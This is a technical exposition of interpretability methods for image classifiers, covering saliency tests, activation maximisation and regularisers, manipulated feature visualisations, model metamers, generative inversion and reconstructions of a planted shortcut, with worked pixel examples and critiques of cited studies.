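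If a saliency method fails the weight test, its maps look much the same with and without the learned weights, at least for the images and measure used. An outline in such a map is therefore not evidence that the network learned the outline. The network may still have learned it, and the method may still work on another task.

Passing the tests shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, the plain gradient of the linear position score from the previous section passes because it is a smooth ramp that random weights would turn into noise, yet the model sorts bars purely by position. Even random dots that explain nothing would pass if they were generated from the network's weights.

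To test whether an outline in a saliency map reflects learning about shape, an experimenter needs a network that has learned something other than shape. The experimenter could train two networks with the same architecture on the same pictures of squares and discs at random positions, one to name the shape and the other to report whether the object is on the left or the right. If both networks' maps show equally strong outlines, the outline in the first network's map is not evidence that it uses shape. If only the first network's map shows an outline, training on shape probably caused it, and the experimenter can then alter the object's outline in the image to see whether the label changes.

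## Images generated to maximise a class score

A saliency map of a white square can show a square just because the input contains one. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it needs no input picture. If the image it generates for "square" has corners, they must have come from the network or the generation procedure.

### The algorithm

Activation maximisation keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe it as gradient ascent. With a limit on the pixel values, it works as follows:

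1. Choose a starting image, such as black, mid-grey or random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient of the chosen score s with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple η of the gradient to the image: f ← f + η · ∂s/∂f.
4. Set any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds (Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000) or until the score stops rising.

Most versions also subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, from the score. The algorithm then maximises s(f) − μR(f), where R measures an unwanted property such as roughness and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

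The result also depends on which score the algorithm maximises. Classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides e to the power of each score by the sum of these powers over all classes. If "square" scores 2 and "triangle" scores 0, the probability of "square" is 88%. Raising the "square" score to 4 increases this probability to 98%, but so does lowering the "triangle" score to −2. An image that maximises the probability may therefore mostly show features that lower the "triangle" score. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the score before softmax. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images that way, but suggest that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

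### The position score on ten pixels

The linear position score for a row of ten pixels, s = Σ (k − 5.5) · f(k), has the gradient k − 5.5 at pixel k. With a mid-grey start and η = 0.1, the algorithm produces these images:

```
Pixel            1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10
Start         0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50  0.50
After step 1  0.05  0.15  0.25  0.35  0.45  0.55  0.65  0.75  0.85  0.95
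After step 2  0     0     0     0.20  0.40  0.60  0.80  1     1     1
After step 10 0     0     0     0     0     1     1     1     1     1
```

The final image has the highest possible score, 12.5, and a sharp edge in the middle. The edge is where the weights change sign, and it is sharp because every pixel has moved to its limit. The model has no edge filter, although a viewer would probably conclude from this image that it was an edge detector.

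The image after one step is more useful for working out the rule, because it shows that the weights grow steadily from left to right. By step 10, the pixel limits have removed this information. A model with weights of −1 on the left half and +1 on the right half has the same highest-scoring image.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, make the same point about linear models in general. They note that pixel limits hide the weights, that without limits the best image is proportional to them, and that a regulariser could make them recoverable again. For the position score, a suitable regulariser penalises the squared distance of each pixel from mid-grey. Maximising

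s − 4.5 · Σ (f(k) − 0.5)²

gives f(k) = (k − 1)/9, a smooth ramp from black to white. For the model with weights of −1 and +1, the same penalty gives 0.39 on the left half and 0.61 on the right, which is still a step. The two rules now have different pictures.

### Form that comes from the regulariser

The squared penalty treats each pixel separately, so it doesn't favour any particular arrangement of pixels, but many other regularisers do. Total variation, for example, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smoother images.

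Consider a real edge detector that uses only two pixels, with the score f(6) − f(5). Starting from grey, the plain algorithm changes only those two:

```
Pixel                        1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10
No penalty                 0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5    0    1  0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
Total variation penalised    0    0    0    0    0    1    1    1    1    1
```

Both images score 1, but the first has a total variation of 2 and the second has a total variation of 1. The second image is best for any μ between 0 and 1. The penalty has filled in eight pixels that have no effect on the score, which makes the best image for a detector of one local edge identical to the best image for a measure of position across the whole row.

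Random shifts can mislead in a different way. Many researchers move, turn or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that the result scores well in all these versions. If the shifts are −1, 0 and 1 pixel, the average score of the two-pixel detector is

[(f(7) − f(6)) + (f(6) − f(5)) + (f(5) − f(4))] / 3 = (f(7) − f(4)) / 3

The algorithm darkens pixel 4 and brightens pixel 7. Pixels 5 and 6, the only two that the detector uses, cancel out, so the algorithm leaves them grey.

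Researchers accept such side effects because plain gradient ascent on a large network mostly produces noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to strides and pooling, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also link it to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Much of the research has therefore gone into regularisers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, added several to make the images more recognisable than earlier ones. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values, total variation and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses random rotation, scaling and cropping, which it describes as regularising towards the statistics of natural images. Zhu and Cangelosi build the image from waves instead of pixels to suppress fine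 noise.

The strongest regulariser is a second model that has learned what photographs look like. It gives the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the second model. For example, if a class score rewards light on the right, a model of indoor photographs might well produce a dark room with a window on the right, even though the score rewards only the brightness.

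Researchers also choose how long to run the algorithm partly by taste. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped some runs after 6 or 32 steps and others after 512, depending on which image looked best, and they state that there is no principled way to choose. In the ten-pixel example, the number of steps determines whether the image shows a ramp or an edge. If researchers prefer images with recognisable objects, the presence of such objects in published images is weaker evidence that the network uses whole shapes.

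### ShapeShop

ShapeShop, an interactive tool by Hohman and colleagues, applies the method to small networks and simple shapes, without the techniques that make images look more realistic. The user chooses between a network with two dense layers of 128 units and one with two convolution layers and max pooling. Both end in a softmax layer. Each class contains one picture and ten copies of it with random noise. Every model in the tool is more than 99% accurate.

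In ShapeShop's first example, the classes were a vertical and a horizontal line, both centred, and the algorithm started from a black image. The image generated for "vertical" contained a dark horizontal line, which surprises the example's imagined user. With only two classes, the absence of a horizontal line identifies the class as well as the presence of a vertical one does. ShapeShop also maximises the network's certainty, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, so darkening the horizontal line helps as much as brightening the vertical one.

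The dark lines faded when the user added a solid and a hollow circle as classes. The correlation between each generated image and its training picture rose to 0.52 for one line and 0.53 for the other. Adding two classes of noise raised the correlations to 0.59 and 0.57. Hohman and colleagues conclude that more diverse data helped the model learn more accurate semantics of the lines. A simpler reading is that the network had to separate each line from more alternatives, so the difference between the two lines mattered less.

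The correlation is also a weak measure. ShapeShop reports its absolute value, so an exact negative of the training picture, with a black line on white, would also score 1. And a generated image can closely resemble the training picture even if the network's rule is much simpler than the picture.

The second example compared the two architectures on four shapes and the two noise classes. The dense network's images captured some qualities of each shape. The convolutional network's images better showed what set each shape apart, and its image for "square" emphasised the corners, which a circle doesn't have.

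The bright corners could mean that the convolutional network detects corners, or only that it compares brightness at fixed positions, because the shapes were in the same place in every training picture. Suppose a square with sides of 24 pixels and a disc with a diameter of 24 pixels have the same centre. The square covers 576 pixels and the disc about 452, and the other 124 or so are in the square's four corners. A network that compared brightness at those positions, without detecting corners, would also give its highest square score to an image with bright corners. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train the network on squares and circles at random positions and generate the images again.

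Hohman and colleagues use the phrase "incorrectly learned representation" for a different network, VGG16. Its generated image for "ocean liner" contains a ship and another object, possibly the Statue of Liberty or a distant building. The researchers infer that the network treats this object as part of the class. The network may really be using this shortcut, since photographs of liners often show harbours. However, the researchers identify the object only by eye and don't report removing it from photographs to see whether the score falls.

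### Why one image cannot show an invariance

Suppose one unit outputs 1 for a bar at pixels 4 to 6 and 0 for the same bar anywhere else, while a second unit outputs 1 at pixels 4 to 6 and 0.95 anywhere else. The same image maximises both outputs, although the first unit depends completely on position and the second hardly at all. A unit is invariant to a change in the input if that change barely lowers its response, and a single maximising image does not show how much the response falls.

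Repeating the search from different starting images doesn't reliably find the different images that would score highly. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a model of a complex cell, a type of cell in the brain's visual cortex. Such a cell responds to stripes of a certain direction and width, almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. The model's response stayed above 80% of its maximum however far the stripes shifted, yet four of six searches from random noise ended at the same image.

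They therefore optimise a whole batch of images x₁ to xₙ together and maximise

Σ y(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is the unit's response to each image. In the second term, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images. The third term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by the preceding layer's responses.

The smallest distance between patterns works better than the average for judging whether a batch covers the whole range of phases. Six stripe patterns with phases spaced evenly at 60° cover the range, while three at 0° and three at 180° do not, yet the average separation is 108° in both batches. The smallest separation is 60° in the evenly spaced batch and 0° in the other.

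For each unit, Cadena and colleagues choose the largest λ that keeps the average response to at least 80% of the maximum for the model cell and 90% for trained networks. The diversity that remains measures the unit's invariance.

The method was applied to the second to eighth convolution layers of VGG-19. In the fifth layer, the smallest distance between images could at least double, and for some units grow up to 100-fold, before the response fell by more than 10%. Units in a network with random weights were much less invariant. The same model of natural images shaped both sets of pictures, so it can't explain the difference alone, and training must have contributed.

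The units lay between two extremes:

- **Texture detectors** respond to a pattern wherever it lies. One responded to a dark grid regardless of where the lines were or which way they ran.
- **Shape detectors** need a pattern at a particular place but tolerate small deformations. One responded to a circular form in the lower half of its patch, in various sizes and colours.

To measure how well a unit tolerated shifts, the researchers generated a larger image in which every crop should excite the unit. This worked for texture detectors but not for shape detectors. Units that tolerated shifts well tended to tolerate deformations badly, and vice versa. The same layers of ResNet-50 had almost no texture detectors, although both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify its images about equally well.

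A unit in VGG-19's fifth convolution layer receives input from only 24 by 24 pixels, so the "shape" these detectors register could be at most a piece of an object's outline. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that such networks rely on pieces a few dozen pixels across.

Olah and colleagues made most of their images by maximising a whole feature map rather than a single unit's response. Cadena and colleagues found that this can hide the shape a single unit responds to. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays coming off it, but the image that maximised its whole feature map looked like a field of slanted edges, so a viewer would have mistaken the unit for a texture detector.

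A generated image can also make a unit seem to depend on a feature that it doesn't need. For one unit in GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet, Olah and colleagues generated a single image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they added a term that rewarded diversity, some images had no eyes and were mostly fur, suggesting that the unit responded to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the diversity term can itself introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

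### Steering the image

The search for an image that maximises a class score usually starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. A network's accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of how it responds to such images, so two networks that classify photographs equally well can yield very different generated images.

Geirhos and colleagues modified Inception-V1 so that the image generated to maximise a class score could show an unrelated class or the Mona Lisa. They did this by adding a small circuit that behaves differently for photographs and for generated images. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

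Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, manipulated these images by retraining a network's existing weights, without adding parts that an inspector could notice. After retraining, the search for an image that maximises the score leads to a chosen picture, while responses to real images stay nearly the same. In a ResNet-50, the image generated for "wolf spider" came to resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

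The copy kept the dog's eyes, its spots and the green of the ball, but not their arrangement. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks responding similarly to the same features in different arrangements. This explanation matches the results with scrambled silhouettes. With a vision transformer, the copy mainly kept the composition.

They also suggest a simple check, looking at the real images that activate the unit most. For "wolf spider", the lists of the 100 test images that activated it most before and after the manipulation had an overlap of 0.56 (the number of images in both lists divided by the number in either). Only one Dalmatian appeared among them, although it ranked first. The check needs suitable test images and may work less well for inputs unlike the training data.

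Both manipulations require access to the weights, so they matter most to an outside auditor. A researcher who has just trained a small network on squares and discs has no reason to suspect that anyone has manipulated it.

### Unmanipulated networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If a generated image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. They measured the similarity of the activations with Spearman's correlation and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

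They conclude that such images don't explain how networks process natural images. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one way of generating images. They acknowledge that some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a generated cat may have unusual colours and still have the right parts. The low similarity in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects.

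Their theoretical argument is about what anyone could infer from a best and a worst image, even perfect ones. A variant of an example from their proofs needs only two pixels, a and b:

- Model 1: 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)
- Model 2: 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b)

For both models, the best image has pixel a white and pixel b black and scores 1, and the worst has the reverse and scores 0. If both pixels are white, the first model gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Someone who had only the best and worst images and their scores couldn't tell whether a new image would score high or low. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general, and even for networks whose output only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter.

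The proofs are worst-case results that show misleading pairs of models exist, but they leave open whether training often produces them. Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. In a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues, participants used generated images to predict which of two photographs would strongly excite a unit, and did better than chance. But the photographs in each pair were extreme cases, and natural images that excited the unit helped participants more than the generated ones did.

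Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. If the image generated for "square" has bright corners, for example, an experimenter can test whether the network relies on corners by rounding those of real test squares and measuring how much the score falls.

### Matching features instead of maximising a score

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks whose structure makes the images trustworthy or giving up maximisation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) give up maximisation in *VITAL*. They were responding to a fault in existing methods, which often fill the image with copies of the same pattern.

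Zhu and Cangelosi's images for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, contain several ladybirds or butterflies instead of one. They take this repetition as a sign that MobileNet relies on local features. Maximising a class score can easily cause such repetition. If a network ends in global average pooling, ten copies of a dog's eye can raise the score about ten times as much as one. Yet Zhu and Cangelosi also conclude from the images for all four networks they tested that the class scores capture global structure and not just local texture. A recognisable ladybird doesn't establish that, because the spots alone might produce nearly the same score.

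VITAL starts from real reference images, such as random photographs of the class, and records how strongly each channel responds to them. It then adjusts a new image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution. An image full of eyes would produce too many strong responses to match. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with earlier methods, including in a study with human participants, and found its results easier to understand.

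VITAL's images are not necessarily better evidence about the rule. For a class, the basic version of VITAL compares responses in the layers before the output and doesn't use the class score. If a network's convolution layers respond to corners but its dense layer uses only the height of the centroid, VITAL could still draw corners for "square", because the reference squares activate the corner filters. Görgün and colleagues' extension weights each response by its relevance to the chosen unit, which could reduce this problem, but they use it mainly for units inside the network.

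VITAL also sorts each channel's responses by strength before comparing them, so their positions in the image do not affect the comparison. The arrangement of a figure's parts can affect the result only through units whose input covers several parts. Görgün and colleagues report that every method they tested, including their own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

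## Different images with the same internal response

A metamer has to meet a stricter condition than VITAL's images, because it must produce the same response as the reference image in every unit of a chosen layer. If the match is exact, every later layer also responds identically to the two images. But if a picture of dots is a metamer of a picture of a bar, that does not by itself show that the network ignores shape.

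### From two dots to a bar

To make a metamer, an experimenter chooses a reference image, a starting image and a layer, and then does the following:

1. Record the layer's responses A to the reference and A′ to the current image.
2. Calculate the mismatch, usually as ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the length of A as a list of numbers.
3. Change the image slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, without changing the weights.
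4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with A′ updated each time, until the mismatch is close to zero.

This is activation maximisation with a different goal, a particular response instead of the highest one.

The linear position score for ten pixels, s = Σ (k − 5.5) · f(k), is a single number. For the bar at pixels 6, 7 and 8, it is 4.5. A starting image with two dots, at pixels 4 and 10, scores −1.5 + 4.5 = 3.0, so its score has to rise by 1.5 to match the bar's.

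The gradient at pixel k is always k − 5.5, so every step adds some multiple of these ten weights to the image. The squares of the weights add up to 82.5, which means that adding the weights multiplied by 1.5/82.5, or about 0.018, raises the score by exactly 1.5:

```
Pixel            1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10
Reference        0     0     0     0     0     1     1     1     0     0
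Start            0     0     0     1     0     0     0     0     0     1
Correction   -0.08 -0.06 -0.05 -0.03 -0.01  0.01  0.03  0.05  0.06  0.08
Metamer      -0.08 -0.06 -0.05  0.97 -0.01  0.01  0.03  0.05  0.06  1.08
```

No other correction has a smaller sum of squared changes. (Some of the new values are below 0 or above 1. If the pixels had to stay within those limits, the largest change would be about 0.23, at pixel 9.)

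The metamer still looks like two dots, but it has the same score as the bar. The score really is invariant to shape in this case, because it equals the mass times the centroid's distance from the middle. The dots have the same centroid as the bar, 7, and need a correction only because their mass is 2 instead of 3.

With ten pixels and one output, there are nine independent ways to change the image without changing the score. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) discusses such changes for whole networks. A network's null space is the set of changes that, at any size, leave the output the same for every image. In a ReLU network, it depends only on the first layer's weights and can be almost as large as the input space. For example, if the first layer has 128 dense units and the image is 28 by 28 pixels, at least 784 − 128 = 656 independent changes have no effect.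 A convolution layer with many filters produces more numbers than there are pixels, so it need not lose any information, but ReLU and pooling can still discard some later.

### The same result from a model that uses shape

Now take a model that does respond to shape. The image has 100 by 100 pixels, x and y are measured from its centre, and the score is

d = Σ (x² − y²) · f(x, y)

For a figure in the centre, this is the horizontal spread minus the vertical spread. A square with sides of 24 pixels scores 0. A rectangle 36 pixels wide and 16 pixels high has the same mass (576) and centroid but scores 49,920.

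The same procedure can turn the rectangle into a metamer of the square. The squares of the weights add up to about 1.11 · 10¹⁰ and the largest weight is 2,450, so the largest change to any pixel is

49,920 · 2,450 / (1.11 · 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.011

Changing the pixels by about 1% of the range from black to white is enough to cancel an obvious difference in shape, again ignoring the limits on pixel values. Each pixel contributes very little, but there are 10,000 of them and all the changes move the score in the same direction, which is how many adversarial examples work.

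The corrected rectangle still looks like a rectangle, and the corrected dots still look like dots. Only one of the two models ignores shape, although both appear to if we look only at the metamers.

To see the difference, an experimenter can draw different shapes with equal mass and centroids, as in the matched-centroid test, and compare the network's responses before any optimisation. The experimenter doesn't use the network's weights to make these drawings, so the responses can't result from exploiting those weights. For example, a bar at pixels 6 to 8 and three dots at pixels 4, 7 and 10 have the same mass and centroid, and the position score is exactly 4.5 for both. The unaltered square and rectangle also match in mass and centroid, but their scores on the second model are far apart.

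### Too sensitive or too invariant

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes this ambiguity in general terms. An altered image can be evidence of too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which image we compare it with. The corrected rectangle produces a very different response from the original rectangle after only a tiny change, yet it produces the same response as the square despite a large difference in shape.

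They also built a classifier whose layers can run backwards. Its last layer contains the 1,000 class scores for ImageNet and many other numbers that don't affect the label. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, and calculated the image that produces both. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so these failures don't come from an unusually poor network. A gradient-based version of the method had a similar effect on ResNet-152, although the scores matched only approximately.

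Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the class scores leave out much of what people use to tell the classes apart. Some loss is unavoidable because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and the output has only 1,000. But if the combined image differs only slightly from the second photograph, the network may classify that photograph correctly and fail only on the altered copy. The experiment doesn't show that the network would ignore the same difference between two ordinary photographs.

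The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues altered an image to match the internal response to a photograph of a different class, while keeping every pixel change below a small limit. When they converted the altered image's internal response back into a picture, the result resembled the other photograph. A reconstruction from a network's response can therefore show an object that no person would find in the input.

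These matching images may not be isolated points. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes paths that lead from one photograph towards another of any chosen class while the network stays confident in the original label. The network also gives that label with high confidence to images on the straight line between a path's start and end. A few unlucky pixel patterns therefore cannot explain everything, although the method uses the network's gradient to choose each step.

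### Metamers that people do not recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for ten vision networks trained on photographs. They used 400 reference photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, boats and chairs. The search for each metamer started from random noise, so that the starting image would not favour any category, and ran for 24,000 steps.

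To be kept, a metamer had to pass two tests. First, the network's responses to the metamer and the reference image had to be more alike, by three different measures, than its responses to the two images in any of a million random pairs from the training set. Second, the network had to give both images the same label out of the 16.

People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. In an earlier laboratory test with the same task, people had recognised 88.8% of unaltered photographs, and the average in the new experiments was about the same or higher. Metamers matched at early layers were also easy to recognise. But with metamers matched at the last layers of all ten networks, people did little better than the 6.25% expected from guessing. Many of these metamers looked like noise, and the wrong answers showed no consistent pattern.

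Neither training without labels nor training on repainted photographs solved the problem. Adversarial training helped considerably, though people still didn't recognise all the late-layer metamers.

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks, which also failed to recognise most of those from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from various networks, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did. The researchers conclude that each network has invariances of its own that the task doesn't require.

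This is good evidence that a late layer can respond to some noise patterns as it does to a photograph of a bear. It doesn't show that the network would overlook a change in the bear's outline, because a search that starts from noise and finds a matching image nearby will return something that looks like noise whether or not the network uses shape.

Feather and colleagues treat unrecognisable metamers as a separate failure from sensitivity to tiny changes, because the networks that resist such changes best do not reliably have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also note that the search might not sample a network's metamers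 evenly, which could affect comparisons between networks.

### How the regulariser changes the verdict

Feather and colleagues deliberately left regularisers out of their main experiments. When they added a penalty for roughness, people recognised more of AlexNet's metamers, but still fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained version. The penalty also made the responses harder to match. With the strongest penalty at AlexNet's first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the tests.

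Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that different regularisers explain why earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions. They compared three searches, all starting from an image of random pixels. One had no regulariser, one favoured smooth and natural-looking images, and one pushed the image to look as different as possible from the reference. The table gives the percentage of results that looked more like the reference than like the starting image:

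| Network and training | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Unlike the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 looks very similar to human vision in one column and not at all similar in another, with the same weights. By contrast, the results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the experiments from other starting images.

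LPIPS, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, made the judgments in the table. For the search without a regulariser, Nanda and colleagues checked these judgments by surveying people. Like LPIPS, the surveys showed a large gap between ordinary and adversarial training, but the percentages sometimes differed greatly. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people chose the reference 99.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for LPIPS in the same check.

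They recommend leaving out the regulariser when comparing networks. This avoids adding natural-looking features by hand, but the result still doesn't measure whether a network ignores shape. Both worked examples above would score 0% on this test, even though the second model does use shape, because the corrected dots look more like dots than like a bar and the corrected rectangle looks more like a rectangle than like a square.

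Adversarial training makes tiny corrections less effective, so the metamers that remain should be better evidence of real invariance. But it can also make a network too invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist all changes below a certain size are more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the class. This makes sense because a small change in total pixel brightness can sometimes turn one figure into another.

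### Matching several networks at once

A tiny correction that works for one network often fails for another because their weights differ. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, used this to filter out the peculiarities of single networks. They matched one image to a reference in four convolutional networks by taking ten steps for each network in turn and repeating the cycle 4,000 times.

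In these tests, late-layer metamers from single networks were still unrecognisable, but those from the group of convolutional networks were recognisable. A group of four transformers did not produce recognisable late-layer metamers. Four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognisability, which the researchers measured with classifiers' labels instead of human answers.

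A group of networks can thus show which features they share. It is less useful for finding the rule a single network follows, because a shortcut that only one of the four uses could disappear from the picture along with that network's adversarial patterns.

### Generating natural images with the same response

Another way to avoid adversarial patterns is to search only among natural-looking images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that researchers can reconstruct recognisable pictures from a network's early layers, which seems to conflict with the finding that a tiny change to the input can completely change the output. It suggests that this happens because the tiny changes contain patterns that are very unlikely in natural images.

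Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, trained a generative model to produce many natural images for the same internal response. One part of the model compresses an image into a short code and can turn codes back into images. The other part, an invertible network, separates out the information in the code that the classifier's response doesn't contain. Running this network backwards with the same response, but with random numbers in place of the missing information, gives a new code that can be turned into a new image. Features that stay the same across these images are probably part of the classifier's response, while those that vary have probably been discarded by the classifier.

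They applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and generated 250 images for each of 100 faces. The direction the face was turned varied more for deeper layers, but glasses remained in every layer, which suggests that FaceNet uses them to identify people. A second test supported this, because adding or removing glasses in generated images changed FaceNet's response more than changing most other attributes did.

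The method also showed how a network's response changed during training. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, learned to classify digits with random foreground and background colours. Early in training, its response contained information about both colours. As accuracy rose, the digit became more important to the response.

Rombach and colleagues also compared two versions of ResNet-50. When they gave the ordinary version only a patch of texture, its response led to images of the right kind of object. A version trained on repainted photographs didn't show this texture bias, and its response to a sketch led to realistic images of the sketched object. However, some of the outlines may come from the generator, as they may in activation maximisation guided by a second model.

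The choice of training images for the generator matters for simple shapes. Suppose a network sorts stars and moons purely by location, and a researcher trains the generator on the same images, where every object in the top-right quarter is a star. The generator will draw only stars for the network's response to an object in the top right, and the network will seem to recognise stars. If the generator also learns from images with stars and moons in every quarter, its samples for that response should include moons, which would reveal the location rule.

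*FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model to convert internal features back into images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for images that differ as much as possible but preserve a unit's response. For a vision transformer, the images were much easier to interpret when the search maximised the difference in a middle or late layer instead of in the pixels. Here too, the images depend on the researcher's choice of where to measure difference, as well as on the network.

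### Reconstructing a planted shortcut

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested whether reconstructions agree with behaviour when the experimenter knows the shortcut. They added a white four-by-four-pixel patch to every training image, at a position set by the image's class. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

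They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested them with and without the patches. Accuracy was almost perfect with the patches, but fell considerably without them for all three kinds of network. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks on all four datasets. Higher learning rates, which make training change the weights in larger steps, increased the drop.

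To make the reconstructions, they trained a generator to produce images that each classifier would assign to a given class. The images for the convolutional networks showed coherent objects, those for the fully connected networks showed a mix of objects and patches, and those for the transformers were badly distorted and dominated by marks from the patches. The three types of classifier ranked in the same order as in the tests of accuracy.

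This agreement is encouraging, but the reconstructions are much weaker evidence than the accuracy tests. They were judged by eye, and the generator's training rewarded smooth images and penalised certain pixel values. The paper describes the goal as resembling the training data "while minimizing shortcut reliance". If the generator achieved that, it would hide some of the patches the reconstructions are meant to reveal.

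The accuracy tests also have a weakness, because a network might do badly on an image without a patch partly because it is unlike everything in the training data. Putting the patch for "3" on a picture of a 7 would be a clearer test, since a network that relies on the patch should answer "3".

A generator can also find images that differ from the training data but still get a confident label. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) uses a similar generator to do this on purpose. A white patch in a reconstruction therefore shows only that the classifier accepts images with that patch. To find out whether the label depends on the patch, an experimenter has to remove or move it in real images.
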